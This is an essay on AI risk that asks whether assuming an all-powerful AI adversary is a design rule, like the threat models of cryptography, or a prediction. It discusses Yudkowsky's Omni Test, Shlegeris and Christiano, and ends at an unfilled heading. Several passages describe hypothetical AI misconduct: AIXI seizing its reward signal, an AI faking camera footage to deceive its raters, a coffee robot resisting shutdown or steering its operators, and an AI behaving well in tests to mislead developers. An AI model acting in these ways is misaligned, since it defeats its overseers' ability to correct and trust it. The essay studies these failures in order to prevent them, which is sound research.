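# Assuming a powerful AI adversary: design rule or prediction?

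## What a strong-adversary assumption is

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Much of the argument over how dangerous one would be is about how much power to assume it has, and critics think that writers on AI risk treat it as almost omnipotent. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object to theories about "nonexistent, idealized, ultrapowerful beings" and find the method closer to theology than to science. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* likens talk of a "godlike machine" to religious prophecy, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". Defenders answer that security engineers assume a capable opponent so that the system will hold if one appears,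 without having to predict that one will. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *AI safety mindset* (2017), drew the parallel with computer security and cryptography, but granted that it is inexact, since an AI that its makers get right is not an adversary. His *Omni Test*, an extreme version of this approach, requires an AI design to stay safe even if the AI suddenly becomes all-knowing and all-powerful.

Whether the parallel holds depends on what security engineers assume. Cryptography is the best place to look because cryptographers write their assumptions down in a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, wants, can do and cannot do. A strong-adversary assumption is the choice, within a threat model, to design against a more capable opponent than the designer may expect to meet. Between the 1880s and the 1980s, cryptographers came to assume a much stronger opponent, but never an all-powerful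 one, and their results depend on the limits they placed on it.

### The enemy knows the system

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for a military cipher, at a time when armies wanted a safe way to use the telegraph. The second, which became famous, is that a cipher must not depend on secrecy about how it works. *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* translates it as saying that the cipher "may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands". Designers who follow Kerckhoffs's principle can still keep a cipher secret, but they must assume that the enemy already has a copy and lacks only the key, a short secret that the sender and receiver share and can change whenever they suspect a leak. In every later threat model, designers likewise assume that the adversary has some things and lacks others.

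Claude Shannon stated the principle mathematically in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He assumed that the enemy "knows the system being used", meaning every transformation the cipher can perform and the probability that the sender will pick each key. He expected the objection that real codebreakers often lack this knowledge, and he gave several answers to it.

Shannon defended the assumption partly on grounds of convenience. It makes the problem tractable and serves to "delineate sharply the opponent's knowledge". Without it, the designer would have to model an enemy's half-informed guesses. He also thought the assumption concedes less to the enemy than it seems to. A codebreaker who cannot tell which of three types of cipher produced a message can treat the type as part of the key. If the three types are equally likely, keeping the type secret adds little protection, less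 than two more binary digits of key would. Finally, Shannon called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because the users of any system must expect the enemy to discover it eventually.

That last sentence gives two different reasons for the assumption. "Pessimistic and hence safe" is a designer's reason, and it would hold even if no enemy ever learned anything. "In the long run realistic" is a prediction about enemies, and Shannon could have been wrong about it. He relied on both reasons at once, and much of the dispute over superintelligence is about whether people who defend assuming a superintelligent adversary may do the same.

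Shannon's theory assumes there is an enemy and assigns no probability to that assumption. The enemy starts with a probability for each possible message and each possible key, intercepts the encrypted text, and revises those probabilities. Shannon describes good cipher design as a "max min" problem, a game with two moves. The designer chooses a cipher, and the codebreaker sees the choice and picks the best attack on it. The designer's aim is to make the least work that any attack needs as large as possible. Because the codebreaker's move is part of the set-up, the designer doesn't consider whether anyone will attempt an attack.

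### Unlimited computing power and a stolen key

One could keep strengthening the attacker and see when the last cipher falls. Shannon went a long way in that direction, to an enemy with unlimited time and manpower, and found that one kind of cipher survives. He defined perfect secrecy by what such an enemy learns. For every message M and every intercepted text E, the probability of M after seeing E must equal its probability before:

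P(M | E) = P(M)

His smallest example has two messages, "yes" and "no", and two keys, A and B. The sender and receiver choose a key in advance by something like a coin toss. Key A turns "yes" into 0 and "no" into 1, and key B does the reverse. An enemy who intercepts a 0 can't tell which key was used, so they learn nothing about whether the message was "yes" or "no". The one-time pad extends this to messages of any length by using a fresh random digit of key for every digit of the message. An attacker who tries every possible key recovers every possible message of that length and has no way to tell which one was sent.

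Shannon proved that perfect secrecy needs at least as many keys as there are possible messages, so a one-gigabyte file needs a one-gigabyte key. He assumed that the key reaches the receiver by some means "supposedly not interceptible, for example by messenger". An enemy who steals the key from the messenger can decrypt the message by hand, without an unlimited computer. Perfect secrecy also doesn't prevent tampering. If a yes-or-no answer is sent as a single encrypted bit, an enemy can reverse the answer by flipping the bit in transit, without learning what the answer was.

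The one-time pad is secure against an attacker who has unlimited computing power but cannot steal the key or forge messages. If the attacker can steal the key, no proof of security is possible. Shannon observed that the key is the only thing the receiver knows that the enemy doesn't, so an enemy who has it can decrypt messages just as the receiver does. Assuming an omnipotent attacker is therefore not useful to cryptographers, because such an attacker would defeat every cipher and the analysis could not distinguish good ciphers from bad ones.

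### An attacker who controls the network

Two people using an unbreakable cipher can still reveal their message if their protocol, the agreed sequence of messages between them, is flawed. Dolev, Even and Karp (1982) warned that a saboteur who alters messages and impersonates users may read protected text without breaking the encryption. *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983) gives the standard description of that saboteur.

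Dolev and Yao consider public-key encryption, in which each user has an encryption function listed in a public directory and a matching decryption function kept private. Anyone can therefore send Bob a message that only Bob can read. The Dolev-Yao saboteur can obtain every message that crosses the network and replace a reply with a different one. The saboteur is also a legitimate user, so honest users will communicate with him.

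Suppose a protocol has Alice encrypt a message M for Bob and send it with her name on the outside. Bob confirms receipt by encrypting M for whoever's name is on the outside and sending it back. The saboteur intercepts Alice's message, replaces her name with the saboteur's own, and forwards it. Bob follows the protocol and returns M encrypted for the saboteur, who can then read it without breaking any encryption.

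Dolev and Yao prove that Alice can close this hole against anything their saboteur can do by putting her name inside the encryption, next to M. They then show that adding another layer of encryption around M makes the protocol breakable again, even though it seems safer. The saboteur takes Bob's reply to Alice, wraps it as a new message from the saboteur, and sends it to her. Her automatic reply removes one layer of encryption. A second round removes the next, which reveals M to the saboteur. Dolev and Yao wanted a formal model because informal reasoning about protocols goes wrong in this way.

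The saboteur also has definite limits. In the model, no one can break the encryption functions or tamper with the directory, and private keys stay private. These assumptions are optimistic, since people do steal keys. Dolev and Yao adopt them to isolate the question of whether the protocol itself leaks when everything around it is secure.

Some of the saboteur's tricks work only if Alice later starts another conversation with Bob. Dolev and Yao write that this "may or may not happen", but they let the saboteur count on it anyway. They call the resulting definition of security "conservative" and concerned with "the worst-case possibility". According to the textbook chapter *The Dolev-Yao model*, virtually all later work has used this basic intruder.

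### The security game

Few people want to carry a key as long as everything they will ever send. Most ciphers in use have a short key, and an attacker with unlimited computing power could break them by trying every value of it. Cryptographers accept this and assume that the attacker's computing power has a limit. Within the limit they set a very exacting standard of secrecy, which they define by means of a game between the attacker and a referee:

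1. The attacker chooses any two messages of the same length.
2. The referee picks a key at random, tosses a coin to select one of the two messages, encrypts it and hands over the result.
3. The attacker guesses which message it was.

Blind guessing wins half the time, so what counts is the distance from one half. The attacker's advantage is

advantage = |Pr[win] − 1/2|

where Pr[win] is the probability of a correct guess. It runs from 0, for an attacker who has learned nothing, to 1/2, for one who always knows the answer. The absolute value is there because an attacker who is reliably wrong has learned just as much and need only reverse the guess. A cipher passes if every attacker with a feasible amount of computing power has a negligible advantage, meaning one so close to zero that it makes no practical difference. Something like 2⁻¹⁰⁰ would do.

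A simple substitution cipher, which always replaces a given letter with the same substitute, fails immediately. The attacker submits "AA" and "AB" and receives one of them encrypted. If the two encrypted letters match, the message was "AA"; otherwise it was "AB". The attacker wins every time with almost no computing, which gives the maximum advantage of 1/2. Against the one-time pad, every attacker's advantage is exactly 0.

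The attacker in this game chooses both messages, which a real eavesdropper usually cannot do. Shannon had already moved in this direction. In his "acid test" for a cipher, the codebreaker gets a sample of the message together with its encryption, because codebreakers can often guess probable words anyway. Letting the attacker choose both messages goes further, and the benefit is large. Suppose an eavesdropper can tell from the encrypted text only whether the original began with a vowel. That eavesdropper could win the game by submitting one message that begins with a vowel and one that does not. A proof that no feasible attacker wins therefore rules out the vowel trick and every other feasible way of extracting partial information, including ways that nobody has thought of yet, so the designer does not have to guess what attackers will want.

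The attacker's powers are limited here too. In this basic version, the attacker never sees the key, receives only one text encrypted under it, and cannot alter other people's messages in transit. The two messages must be equally long because ordinary encryption does not conceal length, so an attacker who submitted a word and a novel could tell which had been encrypted by length alone. Other versions give the attacker more, such as the encryptions of many messages of the attacker's choice under the same key. Each version is a separate threat model that needs its own proof, and none covers attacks such as bribing a clerk.

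### A worked example: the 128-bit key

Take a cipher with a 128-bit key, that is, a key of 128 binary digits, and an attacker who tests 10¹² keys a second for ten years. Ten years contain about 3.2 × 10⁸ seconds, so the attacker gets through about 3.2 × 10²⁰ keys. The number of possible keys is 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If the user chose the key at random, the probability that the attacker has hit on it by the end is

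(3.2 × 10²⁰) / (3.4 × 10³⁸) ≈ 10⁻¹⁸

which is one in a billion billion. A thousand such attackers who divided the keys among themselves would have one chance in a million billion.

The figure holds only if the attacker can do no better than try keys one by one. Shannon did a similar calculation for the substitution cipher, which has 26! possible keys, one for each ordering of the alphabet. He concluded that an electronic device trying one key every microsecond would need about three trillion years. The correct figure is nearer six trillion, because he took 26! to be half its true size. Yet people solve these ciphers for amusement. By Shannon's own estimate, about thirty letters of encrypted English are enough to leave only one sensible solution, and codebreakers find it by counting letters and testing the key a piece at a time. If each test could halve the remaining possibilities, about 88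 tests would be enough. A large number of keys doesn't protect against an attacker with a shortcut, which is why Shannon insisted that "we must be sure that no method whatever will break the system easily". The designer of a 128-bit cipher has to argue separately that no shortcut exists, usually without a full proof.

Even if that argument is sound, 10⁻¹⁸ is the probability that this attacker succeeds given that this attacker tries. The probability that the attack happens and works is a product:

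Pr[break] = Pr[attack] × Pr[success | attack]

The calculation supplies only the last factor, and its result is the same whether the key protects a shopping list or missile launch codes. Estimating the left-hand side also requires knowing who wants the contents, what resources they have, and whether they would rather attack the cipher or break into a filing cabinet. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that an employee sells the key during those ten years. The risk of disclosure is then about one in a thousand, and the ten-year search adds almost nothing to it.

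The same reasoning applies to a bad cipher. An expert who gets hold of a page in a substitution cipher will almost certainly read it, so the last factor in the product is close to 1. This does not mean that anyone is likely to read a particular teenager's diary written in it, but a designer would still be right to reject the cipher.

### Design assumption and forecast

A design assumption is a condition that a system must withstand, whatever the probability that the condition arises. In cryptography it leads to a claim about every member of a class of attackers:

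for every attacker A in the class, A's advantage is at most ε

where ε is a very small number that the designer chooses. Put in words, the claim is "safe against every attacker in this class". A forecast is a claim about how likely something is, which people can judge by evidence and outcomes. It gives probabilities to the attackers in the class, and if it is a forecast of the total risk it must also cover attackers outside the class and the possibility that no one attacks.

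Yudkowsky similarly contrasts ordinary engineering with computer security. A bridge builder needs to find one design that stands up, while a security engineer needs a design against which all possible attacks fail, or at least all those that the opponents "can cognitively access". That qualification defines the class of attacks the design must withstand. He concludes that success in security is harder both to reach and to recognise, since a design that has survived every attack so far has only a probabilistic argument in its favour.

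Forecasts need probabilities, which are not always available. Shannon noticed this problem in his own theory, where the enemy has to start with an estimate of how likely each message is. Such estimates have a clear meaning for dice and urns. He thought they would be too uncertain to mean anything for an intercepted communication between "Martian invaders", and that most practical cases fall somewhere in between. A designer can often proceed without settling the probabilities, but a forecaster has to estimate them, even if the estimate is a wide range and openly uncertain.

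Design assumptions and predictions also fail in different ways. If a bank specifies 128-bit keys and meets no codebreaker in forty years, it has made no mistake, and nobody would accuse it of holding an unfalsifiable theory of codebreakers. But when an analyst puts the chance of an attack within five years at 90 per cent and none comes, that is evidence against the forecast. A design assumption fails when it leaves out the attacker who actually comes, such as an employee with the key. It can also fail by being too broad, so that no affordable design meets it and the money would have done more good elsewhere. Designers therefore still need some view of likelihood, because they have to decide which attackers are possible and which are worth the expense of defending against. Shannon's "in the long run realistic" was a view of that kind. But they don't have to put a number on each attacker before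 starting work.

The difference between a design assumption and a forecast matters to the charge that stories about superintelligence are untestable. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. They argue that nobody can prove or disprove the futures in this literature, only judge how plausible they are, and they want less attention to the maximum possible harm. Untestability is a serious criticism of a forecast, but it mostly doesn't apply to a design assumption, much as the absence of a saboteur on a given network wouldn't refute Dolev and Yao's model. The complaint about attention could still be a fair objection to the effort such an assumption requires. A sentence such as "a superintelligence would find a way out" can be a condition to design for or a prediction, and the wording alone often doesn't show which. If it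 is a condition like the cryptographers', its author should also be able to name some things the superintelligence cannot do.

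## The case for designing as if an AI were all-powerful

In Yudkowsky's Omni Test, designers consider what an AI would do if it were omnipotent. Its defenders think designers can learn from this because AIs with different designs would use unlimited power differently. Assuming an omnipotent attacker is no use to cryptographers, by contrast, because every cipher would fail against one.

### The Omni Test

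Yudkowsky (2016), in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, asks whether running an AI's code would lead to something bad if the AI suddenly knew all facts and could choose any outcome directly. If so, he asks why anyone would write a program that in some sense wants to hurt them and is held back only by ignorance and weakness. An AI passes the test if its designers can expect it to stay aligned (keep pursuing what they intended), avoid catastrophe or fail safely, even with unlimited knowledge and power. They should treat any other predicted behaviour as a bug.

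An AI can pass the test by detecting that something strange has happened and suspending itself until a person has looked into it, so in many cases the right response is to do nothing. The AI does not have to use its power well, which Yudkowsky allows may be beyond any design.

Yudkowsky compares the Omni Test to finding a bug in a rocket's code. Suppose NASA's engineers discover that an alignment of four planets would crash the code and make the engines explode. They would fix it even if no such alignment were due for a hundred years, because the crash shows that the program mishandles some general case, and the alignment is only the instance they noticed. Omnipotence likewise serves in the Omni Test as a case that can expose a general flaw in a design. Yudkowsky isn't predicting there that an AI will become all-powerful.

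From this he concludes that designers should not use guesses about what an AI cannot find out or do as load-bearing premises, his term for premises without which the argument for a system's safety fails. His reason is that people have trouble being extremely confident about the upper limit of an advanced AI's power, or about how fast it could act.

Yudkowsky would have an AI check itself for new capabilities that nobody has vetted, and wait for approval before using them. It then makes no difference whether a gain in power takes a month or a millisecond. A team that instead watched the AI for unexpected gains, with a pause button ready, would be relying on every dangerous gain taking longer than a programmer needs to react. If the programmer were asleep, that AI would carry on, while Yudkowsky's would stay paused. He prefers a whitelist of permitted plans to a blacklist of forbidden ones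 for the same reason, since a strange new option is off limits until somebody adds it.

Designers first assume that every barrier will fail, and try to build an AI that stays harmless anyway. Then they assume that this attempt has failed, and add barriers such as a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. At this second stage, Yudkowsky no longer assumes the AI is omnipotent. The barriers have to hold against an AI with "realistic amounts of power" that cannot break what we take to be the laws of physics. This is an ordinary threat model, and someone has to estimate the AI's limits, so he calls trying to guess an agent's actual capabilities "a reasonable project".

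*Non-adversarial principle*, an article on Arbital, the reference site that carried much of Yudkowsky's writing on AI, makes a comparison with nuclear power. Engineers build a concrete shell around a reactor in case the core melts, but they don't plan to let the core melt and rely on the shell. Developers should likewise keep an unproven AI off the internet, and should be astonished if it ever tries to get on. Yudkowsky (2017) adds in *Niceness is the first line of defense* that designers shouldn't think about barriers first, because that will distract them from working out what kind of AI would not want to hurt anyone.

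### Why exotic failures count as bugs

The Omni Test is a special case of what Yudkowsky calls the AI safety mindset. He adapts it from the security mindset, the habit of asking how a system can be made to fail. In one of his examples, airlines and other companies sent automated messages from invented addresses at donotreply.com, assuming that replies went nowhere. Then someone registered the domain and began to receive them, including bounced messages that contained bank details and information about military bases in Iraq. An engineer who disliked using addresses the company didn't control would have avoided this problem, even without being clever enough to foresee it.

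The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, apply this attitude to crashes. They treat every crash as a security hole, even if nobody can see how to exploit it, because the crash proves that the code does not always behave as they thought.

Yudkowsky also tells a story about a builder who thinks he has foreseen everything. He puts a dangerous machine in a fortress, protects it with a 20-character password, and proves that the program that checks the password only answers "Yep" or "Nope". A cryptographer then explains how to extract the password by timing the answers. The program compares characters one at a time and stops at the first wrong one, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess with the right first letter. If the password consists of lower-case letters, there are 26²⁰ possibilities, about 2 × 10²⁸. An attacker who can find each letter separately has at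 most 26 × 20 = 520 cases to distinguish, though each needs many repetitions to average out network delays. The builder's proof was correct, but it didn't cover how long the program took to answer.

Security engineers worry about strange cases because an attacker might combine a small flaw with others. Yudkowsky's reason for worrying about them in AI is slightly different. He fears that the strange case shows the algorithm is wrong, and that a powerful AI pursuing its goal will select the options where the error matters. One example is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI chooses whatever actions bring it the most reward, and Hutter imagined its creators training it by controlling the reward signal. Nick Hay, one of Hutter's students, pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing the signal from them. AIXI would be working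 as designed, since it only maximises the signal. A weak agent of the same type might please its programmers for years because it had no better way to earn reward, and they would see nothing wrong. The flaw becomes obvious when they imagine the agent with unlimited options.

Yudkowsky thinks this standard suits space probes, the software that operates a reactor's control rods and, even more, advanced AI, where people may not be able to fix a failure afterwards. He doesn't recommend it for everything, since the makers of a word processor, for example, can reasonably wait for a customer to complain.

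Even there, meeting the standard takes time that researchers could spend preventing other failures, as an unsigned comment beneath Yudkowsky's page points out. A safety method that made AI systems 100 times as expensive to run would also fail, because developers would not adopt it. The commenter would deal with problems like that first and turn to the exotic ones once some workable approaches existed, and guesses that this would have been the right order in the early days of cryptography too. This is a good objection to the rocket analogy, in which the engineers can fix the bug easily. To show that an exotic flaw deserves attention before an ordinary one, someone has to argue that it is fatal, easier to fix, or more likely, and at least the last of these claims is a forecast.

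### Removing the assumption

Yudkowsky thinks that imagining more attacks is the easier half of the skill of designing secure systems. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2017, a security professional named Coral calls this half "ordinary paranoia". The harder half is to find the assumptions that an attack would exploit and redesign the system so that it no longer needs them.

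Coral's example is a computer that has to check passwords. The ordinary paranoid imagines a thief reading the password file, so he hides it. In case the thief finds it anyway, he encrypts the file and hides the key somewhere else. He could then encrypt that key with another hidden key, and so on, until he had seven keys in seven places. If a thief had a one-in-ten chance of finding each key, his chance of finding all seven would be one in ten million only if those chances were independent. They aren't, because a thief who has found a bug that exposes the whole disk can read all seven. If that bug accounts for most of the one-in-ten chance of finding any given key, seven keys are hardly better than one.

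Coral's solution is to store only a hash of each password, which is the output of a function that is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, impractical to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the two hashes. A thief who steals the file of hashes can't use them to log in. The designer should still hide the file, in case someone finds a way to break the hash, but the system's safety no longer depends on hiding it.

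Yudkowsky gave the same kind of answer to someone who doubted that an AI left running overnight could improve dangerously fast. He thought the designer should not have to guess how fast it would improve, because the code should be safe at any speed.

Some assumptions always remain, and Coral recommends writing them down as plain factual claims, so that one can ask whether one believes them. For example, one could write that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy (it is as hard to guess as a random choice among 2⁵⁰ possibilities) and that no attacker gets more than a trillion guesses, rather than the vaguer "nobody can guess the password". The limit on guesses rests on further assumptions: the system allows one attempt a second on each connection, and the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections and gives up within a month. That comes to at most about 780 billion guesses. Since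 2⁵⁰ is about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, even a full trillion guesses would find a given password less than one time in a thousand.

Someone who has stolen the file of hashed passwords can test guesses on their own computers, with no login screen to slow them down. At 10¹² guesses a second, they would get through all 2⁵⁰ possibilities in about 19 minutes. Hashing means the designer no longer has to assume that the file stays secret, but they still have to assume something about the thief's computing power and require passwords long enough to match. An omnipotent thief could get past any hash. The Omni Test is therefore stricter than the practice Yudkowsky modelled it on, in which designers remove the assumptions they can and put numbers on the rest.

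### Six reasons to assume the worst

People assume the worst about AI for different reasons. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris lists six and argues that researchers often confuse them. Mary Phuong, who commented on a draft, suggested separating the question of when you should believe that things will go badly, because they in fact will, from the question of when you should focus on the cases where they go badly, however likely you think those are. The table sorts the reasons by her two questions and shows how Shlegeris thinks someone with each reason should respond when told that the scenario is far-fetched.

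| Reason for assuming the worst | Which question it answers | Answer to "that's far-fetched" |
|---|---|---|
| Something is working against you | What will happen | The action is unusual, but a powerful process is selecting for it |
| Most of the possibilities are bad | What will happen | It isn't far-fetched, and we should argue about the proportions |
| You want a solution that is as general as possible | Where to direct effort | Perhaps, but a solution will work however the facts turn out |
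| Your work makes the most difference in bad cases | Where to direct effort | Yes, and those cases offer the most leverage |
| Many unlikely failures add up | Where to direct effort | It probably won't happen, but it is still worth preventing |
| People's plans are usually too optimistic | What will happen | None given |

Shlegeris had confused the first two himself until shortly before he wrote the post. If ten clever people check the plans of a misaligned AI, it will probably find a harmful plan that they miss, so blocking some of its options achieves little while any loophole remains. But the training process that produces the AI is not hostile, so the chance of getting a misaligned model depends on how common such models are among those it might produce. If half are misaligned, the chance is about half, and if very few are, the chance is small. A researcher who assumes the worst about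 training is therefore making a factual claim that needs evidence.

The third reason is closest to the Omni Test. Shlegeris imagines someone telling the inventors of public-key cryptography that they are unrealistically pessimistic to assume that a spy reads every message. The cryptographers agree that usually nobody is spying, but find a simple, pessimistic threat model convenient to work with. Either their work leads to a method that is also safe in every easier case, or they learn that people will need another way to keep spies from reading their messages. This is Shannon's "pessimistic and hence safe" without his "in the long run realistic", so it doesn't depend on a forecast. But Shlegeris would keep a pessimistic assumption only until someone convinced him that it makes the problem impossible.

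The fourth reason looks similar but depends on a forecast. Shlegeris supposes that the odds of success follow a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle. If p is the probability of catastrophe, a small amount of progress on safety reduces it by an amount proportional to

p × (1 − p)

This is 0.25 when p is 50 per cent and about 0.01 when p is 1 or 99 per cent, so the same work does about 25 times as much good when p is 50 per cent. P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People whose P(doom) is well below half should work on cases that are worse than they expect, while those well above half should work on cases that are better than they expect. The argument therefore can't justify a general habit of assuming the worst.

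The fifth reason, which also depends on rough numbers, is that many unlikely threats can together pose a substantial risk. Shlegeris doesn't think a terrorist is very likely to join the people labelling an AI's training data and poison it, but he can imagine about 100 equally plausible scenarios. If each had an independent one-in-200 chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. So it can make sense for some people to work through such a list even though each scenario will probably never happen.

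### Christiano's failure stories

In *My research methodology* (2021), Paul Christiano made the cryptographer's attitude a research method. He wanted to prevent what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most ways of preventing it depend on facts about what neural networks learn, so he looked for a training method that would work however those facts turned out. He proposed a method, then tried to tell a plausible story in which it led to egregious misalignment or produced an AI that could not compete with those built less carefully. If he found such a story, he rejected the method or tried to repair it.

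One method Christiano considered uses human feedback. An AI learns to predict what a set of cameras will show after each action it might take. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI looks for plans that will get high ratings. In his failure story, the AI comes to understand the world better than the people rating it. It finds a plan to gain influence in ways they can't see, and to use that influence to make the cameras show a false scene more attractive than any real future. Christiano thought something like this was pretty likely eventually but far from certain, and that it might take a long time. That was enough for him to reject the method, just as Dolev and Yao rejected a protocol if the saboteur had a single way to break it.

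Christiano's worst case is the worst story he can describe without contradicting himself or what he knows, so it assumes a much weaker opponent than an omnipotent one. In one story, an AI predicts the world by simulating it atom by atom. When he worked through the details, he found a contradiction, because the computer running the simulation is part of the world and can't simulate itself so finely. He dropped that version but kept another, in which the AI uses a simpler model that people find alien. If every method he could think of looked doomed, he was also willing to add an explicit assumption about the world and discard any story that violated it.

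He expected the method to be fast, since thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often easier than working out how it will behave in practice. He also noted that modern cryptography began with informal stories about how someone might learn a secret, and that these gradually became formal definitions like the one behind the security game. He put the chance of finding an algorithm with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 per cent. If he failed, he hoped to have found simple cases that show why the problem is hard.

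Christiano's forecasts from the same year were much milder than his design standard. He would reject a training method because of one plausible story of how it could fail, but he believed that things would more likely than not turn out well. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he guessed that the failure to align AI makes the future 10 or 20 per cent worse in expectation. That average includes the futures in which people succeed, and he thought the worst kind of failure would mean a loss close to 100 per cent.

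### An attacker that no barrier can stop

James Mickens (2014), then a researcher at Microsoft, raised a serious objection to unlimited adversaries in his comic essay *This World of Ours*, which mocks security researchers for taking powerful attackers too seriously. Mickens reduces threat modelling to whether your opponent is the Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. If not, he argues, a good password and some care with suspicious emails will probably be enough. If so, you will lose whatever you do, because an agency that can't break your encryption will find another way to get you, such as replacing your phone with a phone-shaped piece of uranium.

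Cryptographers have the same problem with omnipotent attackers. If a garden shed and a bank vault are both certain to fail, the designer has no reason to prefer the vault. Bruce Schneier (2015) repeated the joke in *Mickens on Security*, and his account of threat modelling explains why it matters. In *Digital Threat Modeling Under Authoritarianism*, he describes threat modelling as working out which security measures make sense in a particular situation, so that irrelevant risks and excessive costs don't distract you. That is impossible if the attacker makes every measure worthless.

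Yudkowsky agrees with Mickens that some adversaries are too powerful to defend against. He distinguishes security against your little brother, major governments and superintelligences, and calls the last unobtainable. He thinks a security professional asked for an operating system that would stay unhackable for a century, with the fate of the world at stake, should answer, "Please don't have the fate of the world depend on that." He concludes that designers should avoid having a superintelligent adversary in the first place.

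His reply to the objection is that the Omni Test is about what an AI would choose. Imagine an AI that ranks the options it has and takes the one it ranks highest:

choice = the option o in O with the highest U(o)

Here O is the set of options open to the AI and U is its way of ranking them. A barrier makes O smaller. In the Omni Test, the designer supposes that O includes everything and checks which option U ranks highest. Consider two AIs that both stay offline today. The first ranks going online above staying offline, but a Faraday cage stops it. The second has no cage, but it ignores any connection that its operators have not approved. With unlimited power, the first would go online and the second would not, so the designer has a reason to prefer the second.

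Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* distinguishes three approaches. Directing an AI means getting it to want the right things in some area. Limiting it means getting it not to think or act in areas where developers have not managed that. Opposing it means trying to stop it from succeeding. The Omni Test tests directing and limiting. Designers should plan as if the AI will get internet access "on some random Tuesday", and ask what it would do then.

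This answers Mickens as long as some designs pass. A design can only pass or fail the test, so the test cannot distinguish between two designs that fail, even if one would be dangerous next year and the other only with godlike powers. A designer could rank them by how much power each would need before it became dangerous. But to decide whether that margin was large enough, the designer would have to estimate how much power the AI will have, and the test was supposed to make that estimate unnecessary.

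A design that passes the test may also be very hard to find. Arbital calls the problem of how to build an AI that never comes into conflict with its operators "a major open problem", and illustrates it with a robot that fetches coffee. The robot can't fetch coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. If the designers make it want the switch to exist, it will want nobody to press it. If they make it want people to press the switch when they wish to, it will try to influence what they wish. If they make it want to shut down once someone has pressed the switch, it may first build a second robot to get the coffee. If every practical design fails in some way like these, the test can't rank them, and Mickens's objection applies after all.

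An exchange under Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* shows how the two sides can talk past each other. An unsigned commenter, probably Paul Christiano (a later comment calls him Paul), considered whether a system made up of several AIs must stay safe if one of them becomes omniscient and the others don't. He thought this would be nice to have but very ambitious, and that its usefulness depended on whether such large gaps in power were plausible. He didn't expect them to open up unnoticed. Someone replied that a system which becomes unsafe when one part gets too far ahead is badly designed, and that it should detect the gap and shut down. When the same person asked what would make Paul's version safe, another commenter pointed out that Paul had only called the scenario unlikely, not safe. That answer doesn't satisfy someone who accepts the Omni Test, but it may be a good one for someone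 deciding how to spend a limited research budget.

### When nobody can read the motives

Yudkowsky's question to the designer, why not write different code, assumes that the designer wrote the AI's goals. This is true of AIXI, and anyone who reads its definition can see that it fails the Omni Test. But the developers of a modern AI system don't write its goals. They choose the data and the training procedure, which adjusts the huge number of numerical weights that produce the system's behaviour. Yudkowsky recognised this difficulty in the MIRI dialogue. He wanted to get beyond "I believe my AGI won't want to kill anyone" to more factual claims, such as that a particular training procedure can only reach networks with a certain property, and that no network with that property would work out how to kill its programmers. He admitted that even this was not yet a realistic example of what he wanted.

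Developers can't safely test whether an AI would reject a real opportunity to take over, because if it accepted, they might not get another try. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), calls the central problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers have to infer the answer from tests that are safe to run, which might differ from a real opportunity in ways that matter. For example, they can't observe how an AI would behave in a world where somebody had cured cancer. The AI may also behave well in tests in order to mislead them. Omnipotence is an extreme case of a condition that developers can imagine but can't test.

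Carlsmith is more hopeful than this suggests. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had the chance. Developers can run far more experiments on an AI than psychologists can on a person. He also thinks an AI needs to be safe only in the dangerous situations it will actually meet. That standard is more achievable than Yudkowsky's, but developers have to predict the AI's abilities and surroundings to know which situations those are, and safety then depends on the predictions being right.

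Reading an AI's motives from its internal workings might avoid the need for such tests. Researchers at ARC, the institute Christiano founded, hope to estimate from a model's weights how often it would do something catastrophic, without waiting for it to do so. They would then train the model until the estimate was acceptably low. This goal is less absolute than passing the Omni Test, because the estimate would be a probability for the inputs the model is likely to receive.

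Most cryptographers believe that any program could be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with feasible computing power could learn more from its code than from watching what it does. If a model's weights were like that, studying the finished model would reveal nothing beyond its behavior. ARC plans to watch the structure form during training instead, but one of its researchers writes that they do not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of using such structure to improve estimates.

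The reply to Mickens therefore works best for an AI whose goals are written down. For a trained system, the Omni Test still gives developers a reason to prefer an AI that would not misuse power over one that merely lacks it, but they may be unable to tell which they have built. If they go ahead anyway, the system's safety depends on a belief about its motives, as it once depended on a belief about its limits. Yudkowsky's own rule requires them to flag that belief and ask whether they really hold it. The more doubtful the belief is, the more they have to rely on the second line of defence, and they need to estimate what the AI can do in order to build it.

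## The case that AI will really behave like a strong adversary

Yudkowsky offered the Omni Test as a way to find flaws in a design, but he also predicts that a superintelligence built soon would be able to kill everyone and almost certainly would. He argues this at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes their thesis that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". This is a prediction that could be false, so the fact that cryptographers assume the worst isn't enough to support it.

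### What Yudkowsky and Soares predict

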